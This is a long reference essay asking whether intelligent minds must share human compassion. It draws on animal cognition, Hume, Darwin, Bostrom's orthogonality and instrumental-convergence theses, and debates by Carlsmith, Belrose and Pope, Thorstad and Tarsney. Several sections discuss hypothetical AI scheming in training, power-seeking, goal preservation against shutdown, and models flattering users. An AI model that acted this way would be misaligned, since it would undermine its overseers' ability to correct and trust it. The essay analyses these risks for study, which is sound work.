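# Must intelligent minds resemble human minds? Intelligence and compassion in predators, people and AI

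## What it would mean for a mind to resemble ours

Humans are the most versatile reasoners among animals, and most of them also care, at least some of the time, about what happens to others. Philosophers, biologists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether reasoning ability and concern for others go together. Some expect that any sufficiently intelligent mind will arrive at values much like human moral values, a hypothesis known as *value convergence*. Others think intelligence is skill in reaching goals and see no reason why it should determine what those goals are. The disagreement matters in practice because companies are now building AI systems that match or exceed people at many kinds of intellectual work. If values do converge, developers will have less to do to make such systems humane.

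Suppose that a person and a crocodile hear an infant crying and go towards the sound. In *Crocodile perception of distress in Hominid baby cries*, Thévenet, Papet and colleagues (2023) played recordings of human, chimpanzee and bonobo infants' cries to Nile crocodiles in a Moroccan zoo, and some of the animals swam to the loudspeaker and tried to bite it. The person and the crocodile might behave in much the same way until they were about a metre from the infant. Whether their minds are alike is harder to say, because "alike" could refer to their abilities, motives or moral values.

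Take abilities. Both listeners can detect the cry, find where it comes from and, apparently, respond more strongly when the distress is greater. Perhaps every intelligent mind must have some such abilities in common with ours. Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, comes close to this view. All active agents, writes Levin, in *The Space Of Possible Minds*, share certain functions and limits whatever they consist of: loops of perception and goal-directed action, vulnerability to damage, unreliable parts, a finite perspective, a desire to understand the world. Only the last of these is a motive, and an agent with almost any goal would have a use for it. Nothing on the list concerns anybody else's welfare. (Levin does want compassion to spread to unfamiliar kinds of mind, but as something that people should work at.)

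Similar abilities can also come from very different mechanisms. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a giant single cell with no neurons, can connect food sources in a maze by short, efficient paths. According to *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026), the organism never represents the route. The short path results from the organism's growth, which reinforces some of its tubes at the expense of others, and from the walls the experimenter built, which limit where the tubes can go.

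Minds can also differ in their motives. The person in the scene probably wants the infant to be safe, and the crocodile probably wants to eat, although Thévenet and colleagues could not rule out that some of their animals were responding as parents would. Moral values are different from motives. They are standards for what anyone ought to do, including oneself, and a person's feelings don't always match them. A father may be ready to die for his own child and have no opinion about what he owes to a stranger's child. A shop assistant may dislike a customer and still run after him with his change, because keeping it would be wrong.

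In ordinary human adults, abilities, desires and moral views occur together, so it is easy to move from a claim about one to a claim about another without noticing. Showing that all intelligent agents must predict and plan establishes something about their abilities. It would take a separate argument to show what such agents want, and another to show what they think is right.

### Terms

*Intelligence* here is the ability to learn, predict and choose effective means across many situations, whatever the goal. A burglar who studies a building for a week to pick the best night to break in uses intelligence, and so does the security guard who works out which night that will be.

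A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something the agent wants because it helps achieve another goal. If a man saves money to visit his daughter, seeing her is the final goal and saving money is an instrumental one.

*Compassion* is wanting another's suffering to lessen for that other's sake, and being moved to act on that desire, as when somebody sits up all night with a sick friend and expects nothing back. "For that other's sake" means that a compassionate person has the other's relief as a final goal, so disputes about kindness quickly become disputes about whether intelligence constrains final goals.

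Two other capacities are often called empathy. *Cognitive empathy* is working out what another feels or believes, with or without caring about it. A swindler uses it when he notices that a widower is lonely and offers him company for money. *Affective empathy* is feeling something of what another feels, as when a spectator winces at a stranger's fall. Neither is enough for compassion, since the swindler uses what he knows against the widower, and the spectator may look away until the feeling passes.

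Cognitive empathy, however, is part of intelligence, since an agent may need to predict other minds. We would expect a more intelligent agent to be better at it, at least if it lives among other agents. I suspect that much of the appeal of value convergence comes from this real link between intelligence and understanding people, which people then stretch to include kindness.

*Prosocial behaviour* is behaviour that benefits another, whatever its motive. A cleaner fish behaves prosocially when it picks parasites off a larger fish, even though it also gets a meal.

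### What helping and harming can show

A person who picks up a crying baby may want the baby to feel better, the noise to stop, or the relatives in the next room to approve. These motives all produce the same act, and one person can have several at once. To tell them apart, an observer has to change the circumstances. If the helper only wanted quiet, earplugs would work just as well. If the helper wanted approval, they should be slower to respond when nobody else is home. A compassionate helper would stay even when leaving was easy, and would be glad if somebody else got to the baby first.

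An AI system might help someone without any motive of its own, a possibility that hardly comes up with people. Developers train a language model to predict human text, then adjust it by further training. An assistant built on one can make plans, send emails and buy goods for a user, and in that sense it meets its goals. Yet Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, argues in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) that these goals reflect no needs or desires of the assistant's own, "not even a desire to help the user". If it professes a wish to survive, he regards that as role play. He was writing about the assistants of early 2024, and he allowed that a longer life and a lasting memory might narrow the gap between playing a character with desires and having them. Not everyone will accept his account of desire, but whichever account is right, a polite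 and useful answer is prosocial behaviour, and any motive behind it needs separate evidence.

Harm is no better a guide to compassion. Half of the human cries that Thévenet and colleagues played to the crocodiles came from babies recorded during vaccination at a doctor's surgery, so somebody had just hurt those infants for their own good. People also cause harm by mistake, because they have to choose whom to save, or because fear overrides their compassion. Compassion may also extend only to some individuals. Adult crocodiles defend their young but sometimes eat young crocodiles. If the defence does involve something like care, which the behaviour alone cannot settle, then the cannibalism shows only that the care does not extend to every young crocodile. Asking whether an animal has compassion therefore requires specifying for whom.

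### The space of possible minds

In his 1984 paper "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds", the British philosopher Aaron Sloman wanted to survey how minds can differ instead of searching for a single line between things with minds and things without them. Yampolskiy (2014) summarises the proposal in *The Universe of Minds*, a later attempt to describe the same space. Sloman expected the space to have many discontinuities, not to form a smooth scale. He called for both a description of what different minds can do and an explanation of how different underlying designs produce those abilities.

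In his talk *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) includes in that space the animals that have evolved on Earth, extraterrestrial intelligence, forms that could have evolved but never did, and every kind of AI that people might build. He also says that several aspects of consciousness tend to occur together in humans, but that some could occur without the rest in a machine. This bears directly on compassion, since such a machine might be aware of its surroundings yet feel no emotion and be incapable of suffering. If he is right, the human combination is weak evidence about which aspects must occur together in other minds, because humans are a single example with a shared ancestry.

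Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, goes further in an essay on the site Read the Sequences. Humans form a natural class because they share a brain architecture, he argues, whereas "AI" covers everything else that could think, and two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. This is a useful warning against asking what "AIs" will want, as though they were a species. But the range of possible AIs is a poor guide to which ones engineers will build. Today's language models learn from human writing, and Levin calls them chimeras because they are trained to imitate people using what people have made. Compared with other possible minds, theirs could turn out to be fairly close to ours, or they could only sound that way.

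Shanahan's essay "Conscious Exotica" (2016) maps possible minds on two axes, human-likeness and capacity for consciousness. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (Shanahan, 2025) returns to this map. A brick sits in the bottom corner, with little of either, and the animals on the map include the bee, the octopus and the cat. "Conscious exotica" are entities that would be conscious while differing greatly from anything in earthly biology. Shanahan deliberately leaves empty the area beyond them, where consciousness would be high and human-likeness very low, and calls it the "void of inscrutability". Following Wittgenstein's later work, he holds that words such as "conscious" get their use from a world that people share with the creature in question. If nobody could make sense of an entity's behaviour, or find a way of being with it, the word would have no application. He places language-model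 assistants at the edge of this void, since they are fluent in human language but have no body and no common descent with us.

Shanahan calls the diagram "philosophically problematic" and says that its purpose is rhetorical. Neither axis measures what a mind wants, which limits the diagram's use for questions about compassion. A hospice nurse and a torturer are about equally human-like and have about the same capacity for consciousness, so they would occupy nearly the same point. If human-likeness included typical human motives, the torturer might move down a little, but a low score could then reflect a strange body, strange behaviour or a lack of concern for others, and we couldn't tell which from the diagram. The diagram also leaves out intelligence. Shanahan notes that complexity of behaviour would need a third axis, and he tends to think that human-level intelligence does not require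 consciousness.

Other maps also leave out what a mind wants. Shanahan mentions five dimensions that Jonathan Birch and colleagues proposed in 2020 for animal consciousness: perceptual richness, evaluative richness, integration at a time, integration across time, and self-consciousness. Evaluative richness comes closest, but it concerns how good or bad things feel to the animal itself. The first map in *Cognition spaces* arranges cells, slime moulds, organs and engineered tissues by spatial, computational and developmental complexity. These schemes serve other purposes, and what a mind wants would be hard to plot on an axis anyway, because goals don't run from less to more. But we can still ask how much weight a mind's final goals give to the suffering of others, and then look for highly intelligent minds that give it none.

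### Four strengths of claim

"Intelligence without compassion is possible" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them may be worthless for another.

The weakest claim is that such a mind is conceivable, meaning that its description contains no contradiction. Only argument bears on this, so observing crocodiles would not help. The definition of intelligence given above includes the phrase "whatever the goal", which makes the claim true almost by definition. A critic may fairly object to that, since on a richer conception of intelligence, a being that efficiently pursued worthless or cruel ends would not be fully intelligent, precisely because of those ends. But this objection mostly changes the wording. Even if we accept the critic's use of the word, we can still ask whether the ability to learn, predict and choose effective means brings good ends with it, and that question is as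 open as before.

A stronger claim is that the laws of nature allow such a mind to exist, since something can be free of contradiction and still be impossible to build. For example, perhaps no creature can learn to predict the feelings of others without partly having those feelings, and perhaps having them always produces some concern. Knowledge of how brains and learning systems work is relevant evidence, as is a credible design. Finding such a mind would prove the claim, but failing to find one would not disprove it, because evolution has produced only some of the possible forms. Similarly, Solé and colleagues map organisms and engineered systems without brains, and they interpret the map's large empty regions mostly as forms that neither evolution nor engineers have produced yet. They also think that physical constraints may explain some of the gaps in such maps, so an empty region needs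 investigation before anyone can draw a conclusion from it.

The next claim is that intelligence without compassion has occurred. The evidence has to come from observing animals, people or AI systems, and it has to show that the same individual is intelligent and lacks compassion. Intelligence is easier to test than a lack of compassion, which is hard to demonstrate for the reasons that the vaccinated babies and the crocodile parents illustrate. People can also disagree about how much intelligence is enough. A believer in value convergence can dismiss any callous animal as not intelligent enough, so no animal will ever be a counterexample unless the believer names a threshold in advance.

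The most practically important claim is that AI is likely to be intelligent without being compassionate. A single example of an intelligent mind without compassion does not establish this, because such minds could exist and still be rare. The relevant evidence is how developers train their systems, what that training rewards, and whether systems become more or less considerate as they become more capable. Animals and people are relevant only to the extent that whatever produced or prevented compassion in them has a counterpart in how AI is made.

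Anything that has occurred is physically possible, and anything physically possible is conceivable. Likelihood is a separate question. Uncaring AI could be possible but rare, or it could be likely in the future without having occurred yet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality* thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not how likely they are.

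Value convergence also has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, a sufficiently intelligent mind must come to care about others, and in the weak version it usually will. A single brilliant agent that was wholly indifferent to others would refute the strong version but not the weak one. The weak version is enough for someone who expects AI to turn out humane.

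## Arguments that intelligence does not fix goals

### Hume, Darwin and Street

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic argument that thinking well does not tell anyone what to want. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argues that we use reason to find out how things are and to work out what leads to what. A walker who learns that a bridge is rotten will turn back if she wants to live, but the discovery would not move her if she didn't care whether she lived. Hume concluded that a desire can go against reason only when it rests on a factual mistake or when the person chooses means that won't work.

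In his best-known example, Hume says it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. He adds that it would be no more contrary to reason to choose his own ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest unease. So the argument gives no grounds for expecting intelligent beings to be callous. Hume thought that most people care about others, because feelings pass from one person to another through what he called sympathy. But he took this to be a fact about human nature, and a reasoner with a different nature might lack sympathy.

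In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin thought that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect came close to ours, but he did not think its conscience would be the same as ours. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, as worker bees do. Mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

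This passage gives some support to value convergence, since Darwin's bee-people do have a sense of right and wrong, but their intelligence does not determine its content. Having a conscience at all depends on their social instincts, so the passage gives no reason to expect one in a clever animal that lives alone, or in a machine. It is also only a thought experiment. Perhaps no creature could combine a human intellect with the life of a hive, because developing such an intellect takes a long childhood and flexible relationships that would change the instincts too. Darwin shows that a conscience that approves of murder is conceivable, and he makes it plausible that one could exist in nature.

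In "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006), the American philosopher Sharon Street uses this contingency to argue that values depend on the attitudes of those who hold them. Natural selection, she argues, has strongly shaped what humans are inclined to value, such as their children's survival and the return of favours. Had we evolved more like lions, males might feel that circumstances called for killing another male's young, and females might not hold it against them. If these evolutionary pressures were unrelated to moral truths that hold whatever anybody thinks, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for our values to match those truths. The claim that our ancestors survived because they could perceive such truths would need evidence, and in her view there is a simpler explanation, which is that parents who care for their children raise more of them, whether or not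 caring is objectively good.

Street is arguing against moral realism, which the next section discusses, but one step in her argument matters here even for those who reject her conclusion. She points out that when people reflect on their values, they test some of them against others, which evolution has also influenced. A more intelligent lion-person might therefore arrive at a more consistent set of lion values. One could object that reflection has greatly changed human values, since people whose instincts favoured relatives now send money to strangers overseas. Street could answer that they extended a concern they already had. We can't infer from either argument what reflection would do in a mind that began with no concern for anyone.

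### Bostrom's thesis and its qualifications

Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis applies a similar idea to artificial minds. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Orthogonal axes are at right angles, so a point can move along one without moving along the other. Bostrom claims that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal", such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating the decimal places of pi for ever.

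The words "more or less" cover some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals. A goal also has to be connected to whatever makes an agent's decisions, or the agent doesn't have it. And a mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis claims only that more or less any combination of intelligence and goal is logically possible, and Bostrom says explicitly that this doesn't mean designers can easily give a highly intelligent system whatever goal they choose.

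By intelligence Bostrom means roughly what this reference does, which is less than some philosophers mean by rationality. He borrows an example from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could be an excellent planner either way. For example, he might book all his dental work for Tuesdays and refuse the anaesthetic to save money.

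The online essay *Arguing orthogonality, published form* describes the orthogonality thesis as similar to Hume's separation of reason from morality, though stated in narrower terms. Bostrom draws on Hume, but his argument does not depend on Hume being right. Even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs can move a person to act without a desire, an agent might have a desire strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring such beliefs. A critic who refuted Hume would still have to show that highly intelligent agents would acquire these beliefs and that the beliefs would override any conflicting desires.

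*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes two readings of the claim that intelligence and goals "freely vary". On the strong reading, nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment. On the weak reading, nearly every pairing is possible in some environment. A world in which powerful neighbours destroyed every cruel agent would be a counterexample to the strong reading but not the weak one. The weak reading is enough to answer whether intelligence by itself brings compassion, because in such a world the neighbours, rather than intelligence, would account for the absence of cruel agents.

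### One planner with two goals

A small example makes the thesis concrete. Suppose that a computer program steers a boat through a flooded port and has time for one trip. For each possible action, it multiplies the probability of each outcome by the value of that outcome and adds up the results:

score of an action = sum of (probability of outcome × value of outcome)

It then picks the action with the highest score, which decision theorists call *expected utility*. The program estimates the chances below, and a failed trip brings back nothing. One version of the program gives each crate of cargo a value of 1 and each person 0, and the other does the reverse.

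| Action | Chance of success | Brought back if it succeeds | Score when only crates count | Score when only people count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the warehouse | 0.9 | 10 crates | **9.0** | 0 |
| Go to the house | 0.8 | 4 people | 0 | **3.2** |
| Go to the pier | 0.9 | 6 crates and 2 people | 5.4 | 1.8 |

The crate-counting program goes to the warehouse and the people-counting program goes to the house. They make the same forecasts and use the same rule, so neither is the better planner. Improving the forecasts would make the first program better at collecting crates but would not help the people in the house, because their presence neither raises nor lowers any of its scores.

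A goal can also give weight to both crates and people. If a crate is worth 1 and a person is worth 3, the warehouse scores 9, the house 9.6 and the pier 10.8, so the boat goes to the pier. With these probabilities, the boat goes to the warehouse if a person is worth less than 2 crates, to the pier if a person is worth between 2 and about 3.9, and to the house if a person is worth more than that. Concern for others can therefore vary gradually while intelligence stays fixed.

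This shows that a planner can be equally good at serving a kind goal and an indifferent one. But this planner stores its values separately from its forecasts, and minds that learn may not be built that way. Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that what an organism learns depends on what it needs. The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), doubt that training would produce an AI with a separate "goal slot". They quote another researcher, Beren Millidge, who points out that full separation is inefficient because the system has to keep information that is useless for its current goal. A boat program that had spent years collecting crates might never have learned to recognise a face at a window. If somebody then switched its goal to saving people, it would be a poor rescuer until it had learned more.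 This is a reason to doubt that such a program could switch goals quickly, but it does not show that a program whose only goal from the start was collecting crates would be any worse at collecting them.

### The size of mind-design space

Yudkowsky also argues from the number of minds that could exist. There are roughly two to the power of a trillion ways to specify a mind in a trillion bits or fewer. A claim about all minds has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one mind has some property has that many chances to be true. So we should distrust any statement that begins "all sufficiently intelligent minds will", including that they will be kind.

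Bostrom illustrates the same space with two people, the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill. They seem very different because we compare them with other humans, but under a microscope their brains would show the same layers and types of neuron. Bostrom also quotes Yudkowsky on the magazine covers that showed an insect-like alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists treated attractiveness as a property of the woman, and apparently never asked why a giant insect would respond to it. Someone who expects a clever machine to find suffering terrible may be making a similar mistake, by treating awfulness as a property of suffering that any observer would respond to.

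The number of possible minds cannot establish this on its own, though. There are infinitely many triangles in a flat plane, and the angles of every one add up to 180 degrees. A large number of cases makes an exception more likely only if nothing about the cases guarantees that the generalisation holds. If intelligence required concern for others, even a trillion-bit space of possible minds would contain no intelligent mind without it. The planner supports the orthogonality thesis better than the size of the space does, because nothing in its design guarantees concern for others.

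In "Sympathetic Minds", Yudkowsky suggests why humans have this concern and other minds might not. MinibearRex, in *[SEQ RERUN] Sympathetic Minds* dates the essay to January 2009 and summarises its argument. Humans predict other people partly by putting themselves in their place, and Yudkowsky links this to mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal acts and when it watches another perform the same action. He calls this "empathy", and it is one route to what this reference calls cognitive empathy. He uses "sympathy" for feeling what we believe our relatives, friends and allies feel.

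Yudkowsky's evolutionary explanation is that brains are too complicated for one animal to work out another's from scratch, so an animal uses its own similar brain as a model. Once animals could do this, only a small further change was needed for parents to be hurt by a child's pain, which gave them a reason to help in many situations. Reciprocity could have extended the feeling to allies. A computer that needs to predict a person could instead run a separate model, without putting itself into a similar state. It could know that someone was in agony much as an engineer knows that a boiler is about to burst. Yudkowsky therefore would not expect human sympathy in an arbitrary AI that maximises expected utility, although he allows that something like it might evolve in aliens.

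The story is plausible, but nobody observed the events it reconstructs, and scientists still dispute how much mirror neurons contribute to human empathy. It also assumes that a machine's designers have kept its model of people separate from whatever drives its own actions. Today's language models produce their own answers with the same network that learned to predict human writing. This makes Yudkowsky's contrast less clear than it was in 2009, though it doesn't mean that the models feel sympathy.

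### From possible minds to probable ones

The arguments so far concern what kinds of minds could exist. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend the claim that intelligent AI could lack human values, then write as though they had shown that it probably will. According to the essay, this overstates the chance of hostile AI and could lead people to give work on AI too high a priority. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a related criticism of Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, who expect AIs trained by anything like current methods to have preferences very different from ours. They support this prediction with an analogy to evolution, but the essay argues that they need evidence.

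One way to argue from the goals an AI could have to the goals it probably will have is to count the possible goals. Only a tiny fraction of them give weight to human suffering, so an AI whose goals we know nothing about will probably have some other kind. Belrose and Pope attack an argument of this form by Joe Carlsmith, a researcher on AI risk. It concerns *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other aim later. Carlsmith argues that a very wide range of aims could lead an AI to scheme, whereas an AI that scores well without scheming needs fairly specific goals. On this argument, training should produce schemers, other things being equal.

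Belrose and Pope answer with a parody about arithmetic. There are 100 million ways to pair two numbers below 10,000, and 19,999 possible sums. Suppose researchers train a neural network on 992 of these additions. The number of functions that get all 992 right is 19,999 multiplied by itself nearly 100 million times, and almost all of them give nonsense for the remaining pairs. Judging by that count, the network should have learned nonsense, but in the experiment they cite, it learned to solve additions it had never seen.

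Such networks could have reached the bad solutions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that classified their training examples almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones. In the space of possible settings, these networks were close to one found by ordinary training, which got 98.5 per cent of new examples right. Training is therefore very different from picking a function at random.

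Some commenters on the essay try to correct the count. Many different settings of a network produce the same simple function, while few produce any particular complicated one, so they argue that simple functions should count for more. This version correctly predicts that networks learn addition, but it gives little reassurance about an AI's motives, because a simple goal need not be a kind one. One commenter adds that good performance in training cannot reveal a capable schemer's goal, because a schemer would give the right answers whatever it wanted. Another asks what the counting adds if the weighting determines the result. He recalls a game-playing AI that learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin, because the coin had always been at the right-hand end in training. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games fixed the problem.

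A post from May 2026, *Counting arguments in AI safety*, explains the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners touching the edge, and a straight line is drawn across the circle at random. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how the line is chosen. It is a third if the line's two endpoints are chosen at random, a half if the line is drawn at a right angle to a radius through a random point on it, and a quarter if the line's midpoint is chosen at random from the whole disc. "At random" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the procedure, and the same is true of choosing a goal at random. In a comment, the post's author adds a biological example. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce something as clever as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction would produce legs, yet clever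 animals with legs are common because selection favoured them.

A commenter there who defends the counting argument objects that friendly goals would get a tiny share under almost any procedure, unless somebody built a good deal of specific information into it. That seems right, but training on human writing does build in a great deal of specific information about people. Using invented numbers to illustrate his thinking, he puts the chance that a superintelligence would be friendly at practically zero if it is randomly assembled, about 20 per cent if it starts from a model of human text, and perhaps 50 per cent after further training. Even on his figures, the chance of friendliness depends almost entirely on what the training does.

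The counting argument still gives some reason not to take compassion for granted, as the post on Bertrand's paradox accepts, but it cannot support confidence that compassion will be absent. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less, partly because they think that training has biases against it. Refuting an argument for scheming does not by itself make scheming unlikely, so their figure depends on their claims about those biases, which their essay describes only briefly.

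### Does "intelligence" change its meaning?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis but deny that it helps to show that AI is dangerous. They reconstruct the argument for danger from two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal (the orthogonality thesis). The conclusion is that such an AI might destroy humanity. They think the argument is invalid because the premises are true only if "intelligence" means something different in each. An AI that escapes human control would need *general* intelligence, the full range of human abilities and more, while the orthogonality thesis holds for *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill in serving a given goal.

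Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises concern general intelligence, orthogonality is no longer plausible, because humans can reflect on their goals and revise them. A person brought up to count grains of sand could wonder whether it was worth doing, and a far more capable system should be able to do the same. If both premises concern instrumental intelligence, it is unclear to them how the AI would become a threat. Chess and Go programs already play far better than any human, yet they have no information about the world beyond the board.

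The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replies that an AI can reflect on its goals and still have no reason to change them. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he imagines a superintelligent AI that wants to maximise the number of paperclips and is considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It must compare the two goals by the standard it already has, the number of paperclips, and by that standard keeping its goal is usually the better choice. An AI that switched because ecosystems were worthier would never have been a pure paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a better purpose.

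Müller and Cannon also object that in the usual stories an AI can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but never "killing all humans has negative utility". Häggström replies that the AI can consider both thoughts but will reject the second as false. If "utility" means winning at Go, and killing everyone would not change the AI's results, then the killing has a utility of exactly zero. Greater intelligence would help the AI avoid the false belief. Häggström admits that he would have to reconsider this answer if "negative utility" referred to objective moral facts.

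He does describe one case in which the AI would change its goal. A stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it can find unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promises an enormous heap of paperclips if it agrees. The maximiser then rewrites its goal for the sake of paperclips. Bostrom lists other exceptions. An agent might change its goals to become a more trustworthy partner, or it might already want to become compassionate, which gives it a reason to value compassion beforehand.

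Häggström's reply succeeds against the claim that general intelligence must lead to better goals, but it relies on an agent with one precise final goal that it can state to itself. People have many goals, some of them vague or in conflict, so when they reflect they can revise one goal in light of another. A cruel man may change because he also loves his daughter and sees her flinch. An AI trained on human writing might resemble him more than the paperclip maximiser, and reflection could then change its priorities a good deal. The direction of the change would still depend on the goals it started with.

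In *Architectural Wisdom*, Chang (2026) distinguishes intelligence, the ability to pursue an objective, from wisdom, the ability to judge whether anyone should pursue it. This is close to the distinction between general and instrumental intelligence. Chang argues that wisdom is separate because the orthogonality thesis would be false if intelligence implied wisdom. But anyone who thinks intelligence does imply wisdom will reject the thesis for that reason. Chang's observation that language models have kept flattering their users while becoming much more capable is better support, because it does not assume that intelligence and wisdom are separate.

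### Why an indifferent agent might do harm

A mind with no concern for others is not necessarily a danger to them, but Bostrom argues that even an AI that only wanted to calculate pi could be. His *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some instrumental goals would help an agent with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. The AI could calculate more digits of pi with more computers, and people use resources it could use and might switch it off.

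The flooded port also illustrates this. If the boat takes the last fuel in the harbour before it leaves, its chance of success rises from 0.9 to 0.95 at the warehouse and from 0.8 to 0.9 at the house. The fuel is useful to both programs, because it raises the crate-counting program's best score from 9 to 9.5 and the people-counting program's own expected rescues from 3.2 to 3.6. But a second boat needs that fuel to reach two people on a roof, and would have a 0.9 chance of saving them. The crate-counting program takes the fuel anyway. The people-counting program leaves it, because the two boats together can then expect to rescue 5 people (3.2 plus 1.8) instead of 3.6.

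In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. He accuses defenders of instrumental convergence of treating several distinct claims as one. Power may be useful for a wide range of goals, but it doesn't follow that a wide range of agents will pursue it. The argument for catastrophe also requires agents to pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and they may pursue some power without going that far.

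Thorstad accepts that AIs will often have somewhat wrong goals. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. The argument for catastrophe requires an AI that cares far too little about human disempowerment, or cares so much about something else that it would accept that outcome. He grants that training has given simple systems odd goals, such as collecting keys rather than using them to open chests. But he argues that language models understand what people mean much better. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

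This exchange is weak evidence because it shows only that the model could recognise the morally acceptable answer, which a callous system with good cognitive empathy could also do. However, it is evidence against the old idea that a machine would take an instruction literally because it could not understand it any other way.

Another philosopher, Christian Tarsney, defends part of the convergence thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He represents an agent's goals by a function that gives every final outcome a value between 0 and 1, and assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. To express ignorance about the agent's goals, he imagines generating this function at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. A goal is convergent, roughly, if an agent with random values would more likely than not have reason to pursue it.

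Suppose that an agent's values are random, with no ties, and that one door leads to outcome A while another leads to a choice between B and C. Each outcome has a one-in-three chance of being the agent's favourite, so the second door is the better choice two times out of three. An agent with more power has more such choices, and Tarsney finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that agents tend to pursue power. He also proves that in many situations nobody can tell which option gives more power without knowing something about what the agent wants, so convergence can't be used to predict its choice. He thinks convergence is more useful for prediction when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

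Tarsney was responding to earlier work by Thorstad and another critic, J. Dmitri Gallow, and he does not defend the whole argument for catastrophe. He says it is unclear whether giving AI acceptable values will be difficult. His result and Thorstad's objection are largely compatible. Tarsney's agent has values drawn without favouring any outcome, which models our ignorance rather than how developers make AI, while Thorstad's bank customer has values that hold him back. Whether a capable AI would take the last of the fuel depends on how much weight it has been trained to give the people on the roof, and neither paper's analysis of power can settle that.

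## Arguments that intelligent agents would come to care, or at least cooperate

Even if intelligence does not fix an agent's goals, it might still lead the agent to treat others well. The agent might discover that morality requires this, or see that it cannot consistently count its own interests and ignore everybody else's. Even if it discovered neither, it might work out that cooperation serves its own goals. People often rely on ideas like these without stating them. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken assumption that AI systems will become more moral as their performance improves.

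### Moral truth and the motive to act on it

Plato's Socrates held that anyone who really knows what is good will do it. Applied to artificial minds, the argument runs:

1. There are moral facts, which hold whatever anybody thinks or wants.
2. A mind much more intelligent than ours would know them.
3. Anyone who knows that morality requires an act is moved to do it.
4. So a mind much more intelligent than ours would be moved to act morally.

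The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), rejects a version of this argument taken from an earlier work by Häggström. *Moral realism* is the claim that there are moral facts, and *moral internalism* is the claim that moral judgement brings motivation with it. Both are respectable views. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65 per cent of metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, against 45 per cent for the opposite view. If the two views were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower.

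A superior mind would plausibly know the moral facts, if there are any. Bostrom, whose orthogonality thesis is the usual target of this argument, wrote in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral thinking, insofar as ethics is a matter of thinking. In a short summary of his paper, Dung also mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazism. This is weak support. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both already Nobel laureates in physics, backed Hitler in the 1920s. Many of the regime's scientific opponents were Jewish or had Jewish colleagues, so they needed no special insight to see what was wrong with it.

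The argument depends on its premise about motivation, and moral realism cannot replace that premise. Consider the crate-counting program that steers a boat through the flooded port, and suppose it is a fact that the boat ought to go to the house, where the people are. We could add this fact to the program's table by putting a tick beside the house in a column headed "morally right". The program would then have the correct moral information, but the warehouse would still score 9 and the house 0. The boat would go to the house only if the program scored a tick higher than 9 crates, and having the correct information does not give the tick any value.

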